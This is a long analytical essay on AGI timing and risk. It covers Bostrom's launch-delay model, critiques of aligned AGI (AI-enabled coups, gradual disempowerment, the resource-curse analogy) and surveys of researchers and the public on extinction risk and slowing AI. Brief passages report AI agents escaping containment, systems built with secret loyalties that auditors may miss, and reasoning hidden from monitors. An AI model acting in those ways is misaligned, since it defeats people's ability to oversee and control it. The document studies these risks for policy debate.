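The most obvious objection to Bostrom's 2026 model is that it leaves out future generations, which greatly shortens the delay that a reduction in risk would justify. In 2003 he estimated that reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years. In the new model, at a risk of 20 per cent, the same reduction justifies about six months. Bostrom replies that he leaves the wider view for other work. He has also said that he doesn't endorse the model's person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that its implications are worth knowing because it may be part of a better and more complex view.

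The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this restriction "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer accusations of recklessness by saying he only worked out what one view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which view to publish on first, since politicians and lab leaders might use the result. This criticism is somewhat harsh, because Bostrom puts "existing people" in his subtitle and repeats the restriction in his conclusion. But Bostrom presents the surgery comparison as simply the right one, and readers are likely to remember the comparison better than the restriction.

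Existing people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want speed for their grandparents' sake. But the wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out. Suppose each person valued humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life. The ceiling would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent if success gives 1,400 years, but from 33 to 20 per cent if it gives 60. Bostrom has replied that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future. That is true, but people can care less about the distant future and still mind if humanity ends.

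The model also treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Few would agree to kill 97 people so that three others could live for 1,400 years. Extinction looks even worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild. Jones's model has the same feature, and he says treating extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom has answered that killing people differs morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that a lottery with certain victims produces more unequal outcomes than a shared risk of extinction. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy alone cannot decide the question.

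### Who takes the risk and who gains

Even people who care only about their own lifespans would want different launch dates. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes AGI would give everyone, so for now an early launch would not make them any safer. An 80-year-old, with about a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, would do best with an immediate launch if the risk were no more than about 32 per cent and research cut it by 10 per cent a year.

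The acceptable risk also depends on income. In Jones's formula with *γ* at 2, an average American should accept at most a 14 per cent risk for instant unlimited wealth if the alternative is no growth, while someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 29 per cent. Bostrom argues that a society which gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain. He thinks the opposite view, that living past about 70 adds little because a person has by then had a full life, confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

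His argument about the worst off holds only if the benefits reach them. If only one person in ten received the treatment, average remaining life after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and the ceiling on risk would be 77 per cent. The other nine would face that risk and gain no extra years.

Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. Surgeons also learn from earlier patients, whereas a failed launch might leave no one to learn from it. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

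Bostrom points out that what people say they want can differ from what would benefit them, and he might reply that they often misjudge their own interests. But a government that overrode the public on these grounds would need to be very sure of its numbers, and changing one death rate moved the best launch date by a decade. Häggström also fears that the paper will encourage Amodei to press ahead, though Amodei later proposed pacing AI instead.

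### Other ways to live longer

Bostrom's results depend on death rates staying about the same without AGI. He agrees that good anti-ageing treatments would change the results. If people knew that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for AGI with a lower risk of death than they would face in ten years at present rates. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and says only that it is more plausible if AGI is still decades away.

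A much smaller improvement, halving the death rate, would extend the best wait from 11 years to about 19 in the case that uses the real rate. Each medical advance that doesn't need AGI therefore saves lives directly and makes it less harmful to wait until AGI is safer.

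## Philosophical and political arguments: would aligned AGI be good?

In some versions of his timing model, Bostrom assumes that life after AGI would be twice as good as life today. That future depends on solving alignment. "We have not solved alignment," Altman said in October 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, and he believed no other lab had either. Even if a lab does solve it, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and only one requires the AI to be misaligned. The other four are someone using an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else, a state starting a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions bringing society down, and people gradually handing over power to systems that do as they are told.

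### The optimistic case

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) predicts that intelligence and energy will become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He thinks they have long been the main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both "and good governance", people could in theory have anything else. AI would speed up research, including research on AI, while robots built more robots, chip factories and data centres. The price of intelligence would then fall towards the price of electricity. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million queries would use about $34 of electricity.

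He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments could seriously consider policies they could never have considered before. He thinks people would find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution, and would still want things from one another because they care about other people and not much about machines.

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is even more hopeful. He imagines a patient AI tutor for every child and an AI adviser for every scientist and leader, and argues that better decisions by leaders would benefit everyone they lead. In Fortune, Shin (2023) described this vision as a utopia of shared wealth and super productivity. The trade publication NAB Amplify reports that Andreessen considers developing AI a moral obligation and doesn't expect it to cost jobs. In a podcast about the essay,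 *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argued that the free market should decide AI's future.

A little evidence supports the hope that AI could improve collective decisions. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind tested a language model that read people's opinions on divisive issues in Britain and drafted a statement their group could support. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This shows that AI can help strangers find common ground, but not that a government would act on what they agreed.

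Abundance would not end political disputes over who gets what. Altman wrote in September 2025 that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to cure cancer, or to tutor every student on Earth, and that nobody wants to choose between them. He was arguing for more data centres, but any finite supply of computing power would still leave someone to decide what comes first, and more intelligence would not create more seafront land or seats in parliament. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it won't be. Altman does attach conditions, though. He wants developers to solve alignment first, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

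### Whose intentions?

Altman defines alignment as getting AI to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". This makes the claim that aligned AGI would be good almost true by definition, because a system that gives everyone what they want can hardly make the world worse. The difficulty is then in determining what people want collectively.

Suppose three equally large groups disagree about how to spend the gains from AGI. The first group's order of preference is cash payments, hospitals, space travel; the second's is hospitals, space travel, cash; and the third's is space travel, cash, hospitals. Two thirds of people then prefer cash to hospitals, two thirds prefer hospitals to space travel, and two thirds prefer space travel to cash. However well an AGI understood these people, a majority would prefer some other option to whichever one it chose. Somebody would have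 to choose a voting rule, and that choice could decide the result.

Under the narrower definition, an aligned AGI does what its developers or users intend. This avoids the puzzle but gives less assurance that AGI would be good, since it would serve whoever gives the orders. OpenAI recognises the problem. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that most people could live more meaningful lives than today but that this "is not guaranteed", and that it matters whether few or many people hold power. OpenAI said in June that it wanted to empower people broadly, not concentrate power in a few companies, governments or individuals. These are good aims, but aligning AGI would do nothing by itself to achieve them.

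### Power without soldiers or officials

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out. The troops did not, the lawmakers voted the decree down, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

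Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs. They describe three routes to a coup, all of which better alignment makes more reliable. A head of state could openly make military and government AI loyal to himself instead of to the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that later spreads through the army and the civil service. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities such as superhuman hacking and strategy.

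A plot with fewer conspirators is also less likely to be exposed. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, one that needs 1,000 people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while one that needs ten has about a 90 per cent chance.

Companies as well as governments could gain this kind of power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a lab's internal systems may acquire abilities that only states have had, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without democratic oversight. It adds that power could shift without anyone plotting to seize it, if a government came to depend on one company's AI for its most important operations.

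An early economic lead might also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that when growth keeps speeding up, a country slightly further along the same curve produces a growing multiple of its rival's output. With ordinary growth that doubles output each year, a country one year ahead always produces twice as much as its rival. If instead the rival's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*) and the leader's is 1/(9 − *t*), the leader begins only 11 per cent ahead but produces twice as much after eight years and 11 times as much after 8.9. Real growth would run into limits before it became infinite, and rivals could copy or steal the leader's technology. Automated armies give rivals another reason to steal, because hackers who break into one could take control of it as well as disable it.

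One reply, from Andreessen's essay, is that AI will spread because the owner of a valuable technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. This has been true of chatbots, but it is less true of the abilities that would matter in a coup. OpenAI has limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, for good safety reasons. This keeps dangerous tools away from criminals, but it also leaves them with the company and its chosen partners. Giving them to everyone would be worse, so the sensible course is to give them to several institutions that can check one another, such as rival companies, courts and parliaments.

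Aligned AI could also make coups harder. Developers could train military systems to refuse illegal orders, and a system that reliably refuses may be safer than a conscript who might obey out of fear. Outside auditors could search models for hidden loyalties, although nobody can yet be sure of finding one. These protections have to be in place before the systems are deployed, because a ruler who already commands a loyal automated army has no reason to accept them. There is good evidence that coups depend on human cooperation, but the claim that AI could replace enough of the people involved is still a forecast.

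### Gradual disempowerment

People can lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

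In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and payment for labour has stayed at about 60 per cent for more than a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. AGI could do both. It could also do the new jobs that appear, so the usual argument that new jobs will replace old ones may not hold.

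Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision would lose to one that lets AI decide. Investors would favour businesses whose AI workers can be copied for the price of computing power. Employers must pay taxes and meet safety standards when they employ people, but have few such duties when they use AI. Young people would see less reason to train for work that machines will soon do, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to automate. Companies made rich by AI could lobby against laws that protect human workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI would depend less on its citizens' consent.

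The result might look like success for a long time. Suppose the economy grows 20-fold while people's share of its income falls from all of it to a tenth. People would be twice as rich, but AI systems or AI-run businesses would direct nine tenths of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford what they need. If competition from data centres and robot factories raised the price of land tenfold while people's incomes only doubled, people could afford only a fifth as much land.

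Retired people are a good counterexample to the link between work and influence. They do little paid work, yet governments in many rich countries treat them generously because they vote. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and they earned their claims when the economy needed their work. If nobody's work were needed, people would have only their votes and their property. Shares in AI companies could help a great deal by providing income without work, but they would hold their value only as long as courts and police were willing to enforce property rights.

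The history of voting is mixed on this point, since people have sometimes won rights because they were needed and sometimes by persuading others that they deserved them. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war in which it had badly needed them as soldiers and factory workers. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any such emergency.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that theories of this kind assume AI will keep advancing uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment would be very visible, and voters who still had power might use it to slow automation or tax it heavily. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country or company that resists will fall behind those that don't, so this is another race that only rules binding all the competitors could stop. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.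 They explain how it could happen but don't estimate its probability, and the long stability of labour's share of income shows that the decisive change had not yet begun on a national scale when they wrote.

### The intelligence curse and the oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares states with AGI to states with oil. Governments that live on oil money need little from their citizens and often neglect or repress them, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that get their income from AI will likewise have less reason to invest in ordinary people. Keller similarly writes that once a government doesn't depend on its citizens' labour, expecting them to live well takes great faith in the kindness of rulers or in the power of people who do no economically valuable work.

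Equatorial Guinea fits the theory, since oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but most of its people stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. Norway is a counterexample. Its government taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, saves the money in a fund worth about $2 trillion, and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund a year, or roughly $11,000 per Norwegian.

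Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found large oil fields in 1969, so its parliament could decide what to do with the money. This suggests that good institutions can prevent the resource curse if they come first. But Norway is a weak test of the case that worries Drago and Laine, because most of its economy still depends on people who work and pay taxes. The statistical evidence for the curse is also disputed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy across 113 countries. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, with some data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

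Qatar is a closer comparison. Its citizens pay no income tax, receive free health care and very often have comfortable government jobs. They have little say in how the country is run. In 2021 they elected most of an advisory council for the first time, but a referendum in 2024 ended those elections. If AGI made everyone live like a Qatari citizen, most of the world would be much richer than it is now but less free than people in a democracy.

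Qatar also shows that being needed doesn't always protect people. Migrants make up nearly nine tenths of its population and do most of the work, yet they have far fewer rights than citizens. Slave economies depended even more completely on the labour of enslaved people. Being needed gives workers power only when they can withhold their labour, by striking or leaving. AGI would take that power away from workers who have it, but many people have never had it, and for them cheap medicine and education could be a clear improvement.

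Since 1982, Alaska has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor halved the payment. A similar dividend from AI could keep people out of poverty, but recipients would need political power to protect it. Drago and Laine therefore want to strengthen democratic institutions and to spread AI that helps people do their own work. They also favour technical defences against misuse, so that governments have less reason to put all powerful AI under central control.

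### If nobody needs your work

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do with their lives if politics went well, everyone was rich and nobody had to work. He argues that they could still raise children, keep fit or learn things for a purpose, but that fully developed technology might make even these efforts unnecessary. A machine might be the better parent, a drug might replace exercise, and a direct change to the brain might replace study. People would then have nothing useful to do that required their own effort.

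Bostrom has several answers. The first is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, since a life of intense and lasting enjoyment would be worth a lot even without achievement. People could also have richer experiences, such as a deep appreciation of music or nature. They could do things for their own sake, and they could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to get the ball into the hole using only clubs. Some purposes would also remain that no machine could take over, because they involve other people or a tradition. For example, a friend may want you at her wedding and not accept a robot in your place.

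Chess supports part of this. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and more people play now than ever. But chess players can still do useful things outside chess, so their example doesn't show that games could fill a whole life.

Studies of people without jobs give mixed evidence on whether life without work is bad for them. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The unemployed had much more free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in village life. They were also very poor, so it is hard to separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, though little else in their lives changed. This suggests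 that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what society expects, and expectations can change. Retired people can still be useful to their families, however, so nobody has tested the effects of the deeper redundancy that Bostrom describes.

A society could also keep some work for people, for example through a law requiring human judges or teachers. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", according to TechRadar's report of that title. But if everyone knew that a machine would do the job better, such a law would preserve the job more than the need for a person to do it. People who value being needed would lose something that no institution could fully restore. Whether this loss outweighs an end to poverty and most disease is a question of values, and someone who now does exhausting work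 for little pay may answer it differently from a philosopher.

### Obedience without control

Self-rule is a separate matter from purpose. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the slave of a kind master is still unfree, because everything he has depends on the master's goodwill. People would not be slaves in this sense to an AGI that obeys them. But an obedient system may still escape their control if it is far beyond their understanding, as OpenAI's leaders conceded in *People must remain in control of the future*.

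This could be true for several reasons. People can only intend what they can understand. A minister may ask for a tax law that raises growth without hurting the poor, but she has no intentions about the thousands of side effects she can't foresee, so the system has to settle those itself. She also can't check its work. The agents that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years. And when the system explains its plan, it decides which options and facts she sees, so even an honest explanation shapes what she will want.

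She could still reject the plan. But if the system's advice has usually been good and rival countries follow the advice of their own systems, refusing puts her country at a disadvantage and eventually becomes rare. People would keep the formal right to decide, but the system would make the real decisions.

People already rely on experts they don't understand, such as surgeons and pilots, without losing control of their lives, because other experts check the surgeons and passengers can see whether planes arrive. Such checks work for decisions that are frequent, reversible and quick to show results, but they are much less reassuring for a decision that a country makes once, such as giving up its human-run army. Simpler AI systems that people trust could help to check more advanced ones, but people would need a way to tell when the advanced systems had become too capable for the simpler ones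 to check.

The evidence for this argument is indirect, because nobody has observed a system so advanced that people cannot understand it at all. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it may become harder to monitor models through their written reasoning as they do more of their computation without showing it. People may also lose the skills they would need to take back control. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after doctors at four Polish clinics got used to AI help with colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of the patients they examined without it, down from 28 per cent before. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop.

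OpenAI's argument concerns superintelligence, but the Navier–Stokes example shows that volume and speed can cause the same problem. Ten thousand agents no smarter than a good mathematician can still produce more than anyone can read. Limiting the intelligence of each model would not prevent this, so people would also need to limit how much the agents do without approval. Business Today reports that Altman and Brockman reject a gradual handover of control to AI and want companies to guard against both accidental and intentional transfers.

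### Which objections better institutions could meet

An objection holds against any AGI only if no arrangement of laws, ownership and access would remove it.

| Objection | What could meet it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes power | Divided access, outside audits, AI that refuses illegal orders | Past coups show that soldiers' refusal matters; no AI has yet replaced them |
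| Institutions stop serving people | Secure voting rights and shared ownership, with rules that bind competitors too | Oil states, which are a partial comparison with mixed results |
| Nobody is needed | Only part of it: new customs, and work reserved for people | Studies of unemployment and retirement, but none of full redundancy |
| Nobody understands the system | Limits on capability and on unapproved action | Growing difficulty in monitoring models; otherwise argument |

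The loss of being needed is the only objection that comes close to applying to every form of AGI, and even it depends on people using AGI for nearly everything. The objection that people could lose control through lack of understanding is strongest against superintelligence. The two political objections are reasons to want better institutions before AGI arrives, since people will have less power to demand them once governments and employers can do without their work. Labs can't rely on alignment research to solve these problems, because three of the four could arise with a system that does exactly what it is told, and the other could arise from how much people ask it to do.

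## Surveys: what researchers, lab employees and the public think

If better institutions have to come before AGI, it matters what people want now, which polls can measure. Surveys of AI researchers are useful for a different reason, since researchers may know something about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

### What researchers expect

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It released its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before any of the models behind the slowdowns of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024),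 used answers from October 2023.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the sample | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Year with an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with an even chance that machines can fully take over every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance of extinction or similar | 16.2% | 18.3% |

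The forecasts of when machines will outperform people assume that science continues without major disruption, so they can't support the claim that AI will reach that level whether or not people try to stop it. They also change quickly. The predicted date for machines doing every task moved about 12 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey of a different panel. One question was about a narrower milestone, an AI model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert saw an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Such a model could fall well short of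 AGI, so these dates don't contradict the later ones in the table. The groups' medians differ by up to nine years, even though researchers can measure this milestone.

### One survey, two dates

The 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098 comes from a difference in wording. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", or machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", or machines that can do the same for every occupation.

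An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers expect the second milestone more than half a century after the first. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of tests and programs when asked about tasks, but of surgeons and judges when asked about occupations.

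A journalist could report either date as what AI researchers expect, and a lab that wanted to make AGI sound close would choose 2042. Neither date is precise enough to use as a deadline, but the direction of change is more reliable, because both dates moved closer when AI Impacts repeated the same questions.

### Estimates of extinction risk

The extinction question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. In the 2024 answers a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1 per cent or less and a quarter at 25 per cent or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

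The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few people change their answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that one version of the question already had a median answer of 10 per cent in 2023.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for a probability of extinction encourages people to take the idea seriously. AI Impacts partly answers this objection by also asking researchers to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" is still about 5 per cent, though this more balanced question also gives human extinction as an example. Portfolio reports that when another study asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their main concern in their own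 words, only 3 per cent mentioned existential risk. Many researchers who give a probability of 10 per cent when asked may otherwise seldom think about the danger.

The low response rate is a further weakness. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in 2023, but the more worried members of each group may still have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has argued for slowing AI down, but the researchers in her survey were divided. Slower development would make 34 per cent of them most optimistic about the next five years, while 34 per cent chose faster development and 29 per cent the present pace.

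Other estimates differ partly because the questions were different. An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at about 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, but that figure covers only extinction and only this century. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. The study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, so its figures are little guide to the chance of extinction.

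Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The estimates do vary so widely that their median is a poor substitute for a measured risk. In Jones's model, faster growth alone justified a one-off risk of about 5 per cent when the curvature of utility was 2. The median researcher's estimate is above that limit, and those of the most optimistic quarter are well below it. But one of Hanania's readers makes the good point that 2 per cent and 17 per cent justify much the same policy, since both are far too high. Another notes that some low estimates may already assume that governments will restrict AI. Citing such an estimate as a reason not to restrict AI would be circular.

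### Do researchers expect more good than harm?

In 2023, 68 per cent of researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, which supports the claim that AGI would be beneficial. They weren't asked to assume that AI would be aligned, so they had allowed for the chance that it wouldn't be. But nearly half of these optimists also saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

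Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller, more recent survey, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good and 29 per cent expected it to be bad. More than a fifth thought AGI already existed, and only 4 per cent thought it impossible. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026) appears to describe the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, and reports that more than half would slow or stop it. Even if the 103 researchers were a random sample, these figures would have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

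*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cites a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77 per cent said they would prioritise designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. This is some evidence against the claim that AGI is necessary, since people who thought humanity urgently needed it would probably have chosen differently, though researchers who see no need to hurry could still expect AGI to do good.

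### Lab employees

AI Impacts draws its survey sample from conferences where frontier labs now publish less, so lab staff are probably underrepresented. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) fills part of this gap with interviews of 25 researchers from labs and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Lab researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased systems, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join a lab.

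*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three of the estimates employees gave after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't be averaged, because Williams's estimate assumes nobody intervenes and Hubinger doesn't specify a scenario.

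In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Researchers can't test a forecast of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true, but they can test the steps that would lead to it, such as whether AI systems escape containment. OpenAI's agents did so in July, which makes that step more credible but doesn't support any particular probability of extinction.

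### Open letters

An open letter doesn't measure how common a view is, because only people who agree sign it. Such self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the talk at a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer to a question much like AI Impacts' was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

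The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a longtime ally of President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. The idea therefore appeals to people who agree on little else, but the number of signatures doesn't measure what share of the public supports it.

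Employees of AI firms signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, two months before Amodei published an essay of almost the same name. Employees take some risk by signing, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction than an outsider's. The signatures also help to show the minimum number of employees who agree. If 1,000 people sign at companies that employ 10,000, at least a tenth of the staff agree, and others may agree but not sign because they fear for their jobs.

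In 2023, Altman and other lab leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that reducing that risk should be a global priority. It didn't commit anyone to slowing down, so they could sign it and keep competing to build AGI.

### What the public wants

In four September 2026 polls, Americans gave their views on slowing AI. The figures below come from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Kommersant (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Interfax (2026).

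| Pollster and sample | Question | For slowing | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters | Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% | 25% |
| Public First for Politico, 2,100 adults | Pause advanced AI, or continue for the benefits? | 48% | 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI be good or bad? | 55% | 13% |
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% | 35% |

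Support for slowing was lowest in the Politico poll, which mentioned the benefits of continuing. It was highest for the bill, but that question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so we can't tell how many people want the ban alone. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for this policy, but other pollsters have found similar caution.

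The concern spans both parties and predates the AP-NORC poll. In that poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026). Coxon's resignation received wide coverage that September and may have raised the numbers. But in October 2025, almost a year earlier, 53 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

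Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Digi24 calls this a majority for a pause, though in Germany and the United States it was the most popular answer but not a majority.

Pollsters ask much more often whether people want to slow AI than whether they think anyone can. The questions closest to the second are about rival countries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought safe development was more important than staying ahead of the world, and 23 per cent thought the opposite. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 65 per cent wanted American companies to pace AI development even if China wouldn't agree to do the same. Most respondents therefore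 don't accept Bessent's argument that the United States can't slow down because China won't. They may still not campaign for a slowdown if they doubt that their government will listen.

### What opinion can establish

Public opinion is much better evidence of whether people consent to the risks of AGI than of how large those risks are. Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population. A poll doesn't count as consent, because respondents may know little about the subject and their answers aren't binding. But a lab can hardly claim that the public has accepted the risk when only 31 per cent of Americans want development to continue for the benefits.

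A lab could answer that elected governments allow it to operate, much as they allow airports to open. This is a fair point, but American voters have never had a clear choice between racing to build AGI and slowing down. People in other countries would share the danger without having elected the government that permits it.

Public opinion also affects whether a slowdown is politically possible. Majorities for slowing AI weaken the premise that nobody can hold back every capable actor, at least in the United States, where the leading labs are, because politicians could win votes by restraining those labs. But Congress doesn't always act on public opinion, so the polls don't refute the premise. About nine in ten Americans have long supported background checks for all gun buyers, and Congress has never required them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI better,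 so voters who care about the issue may not know whom to support. These polls also don't cover China.

Defenders of the labs can reply that slowing down seems to have no downside when a pollster asks about it. In the YouGov poll, 85 per cent of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. People who favour a slowdown might change their minds if they knew it would delay a cancer treatment. Rodriguez partly answers this by pointing out that governments could stop companies from building more powerful models while everyone kept using today's. Researchers could go on finding new uses for existing models, but that wouldn't help a patient whose cure depends on a more powerful one.

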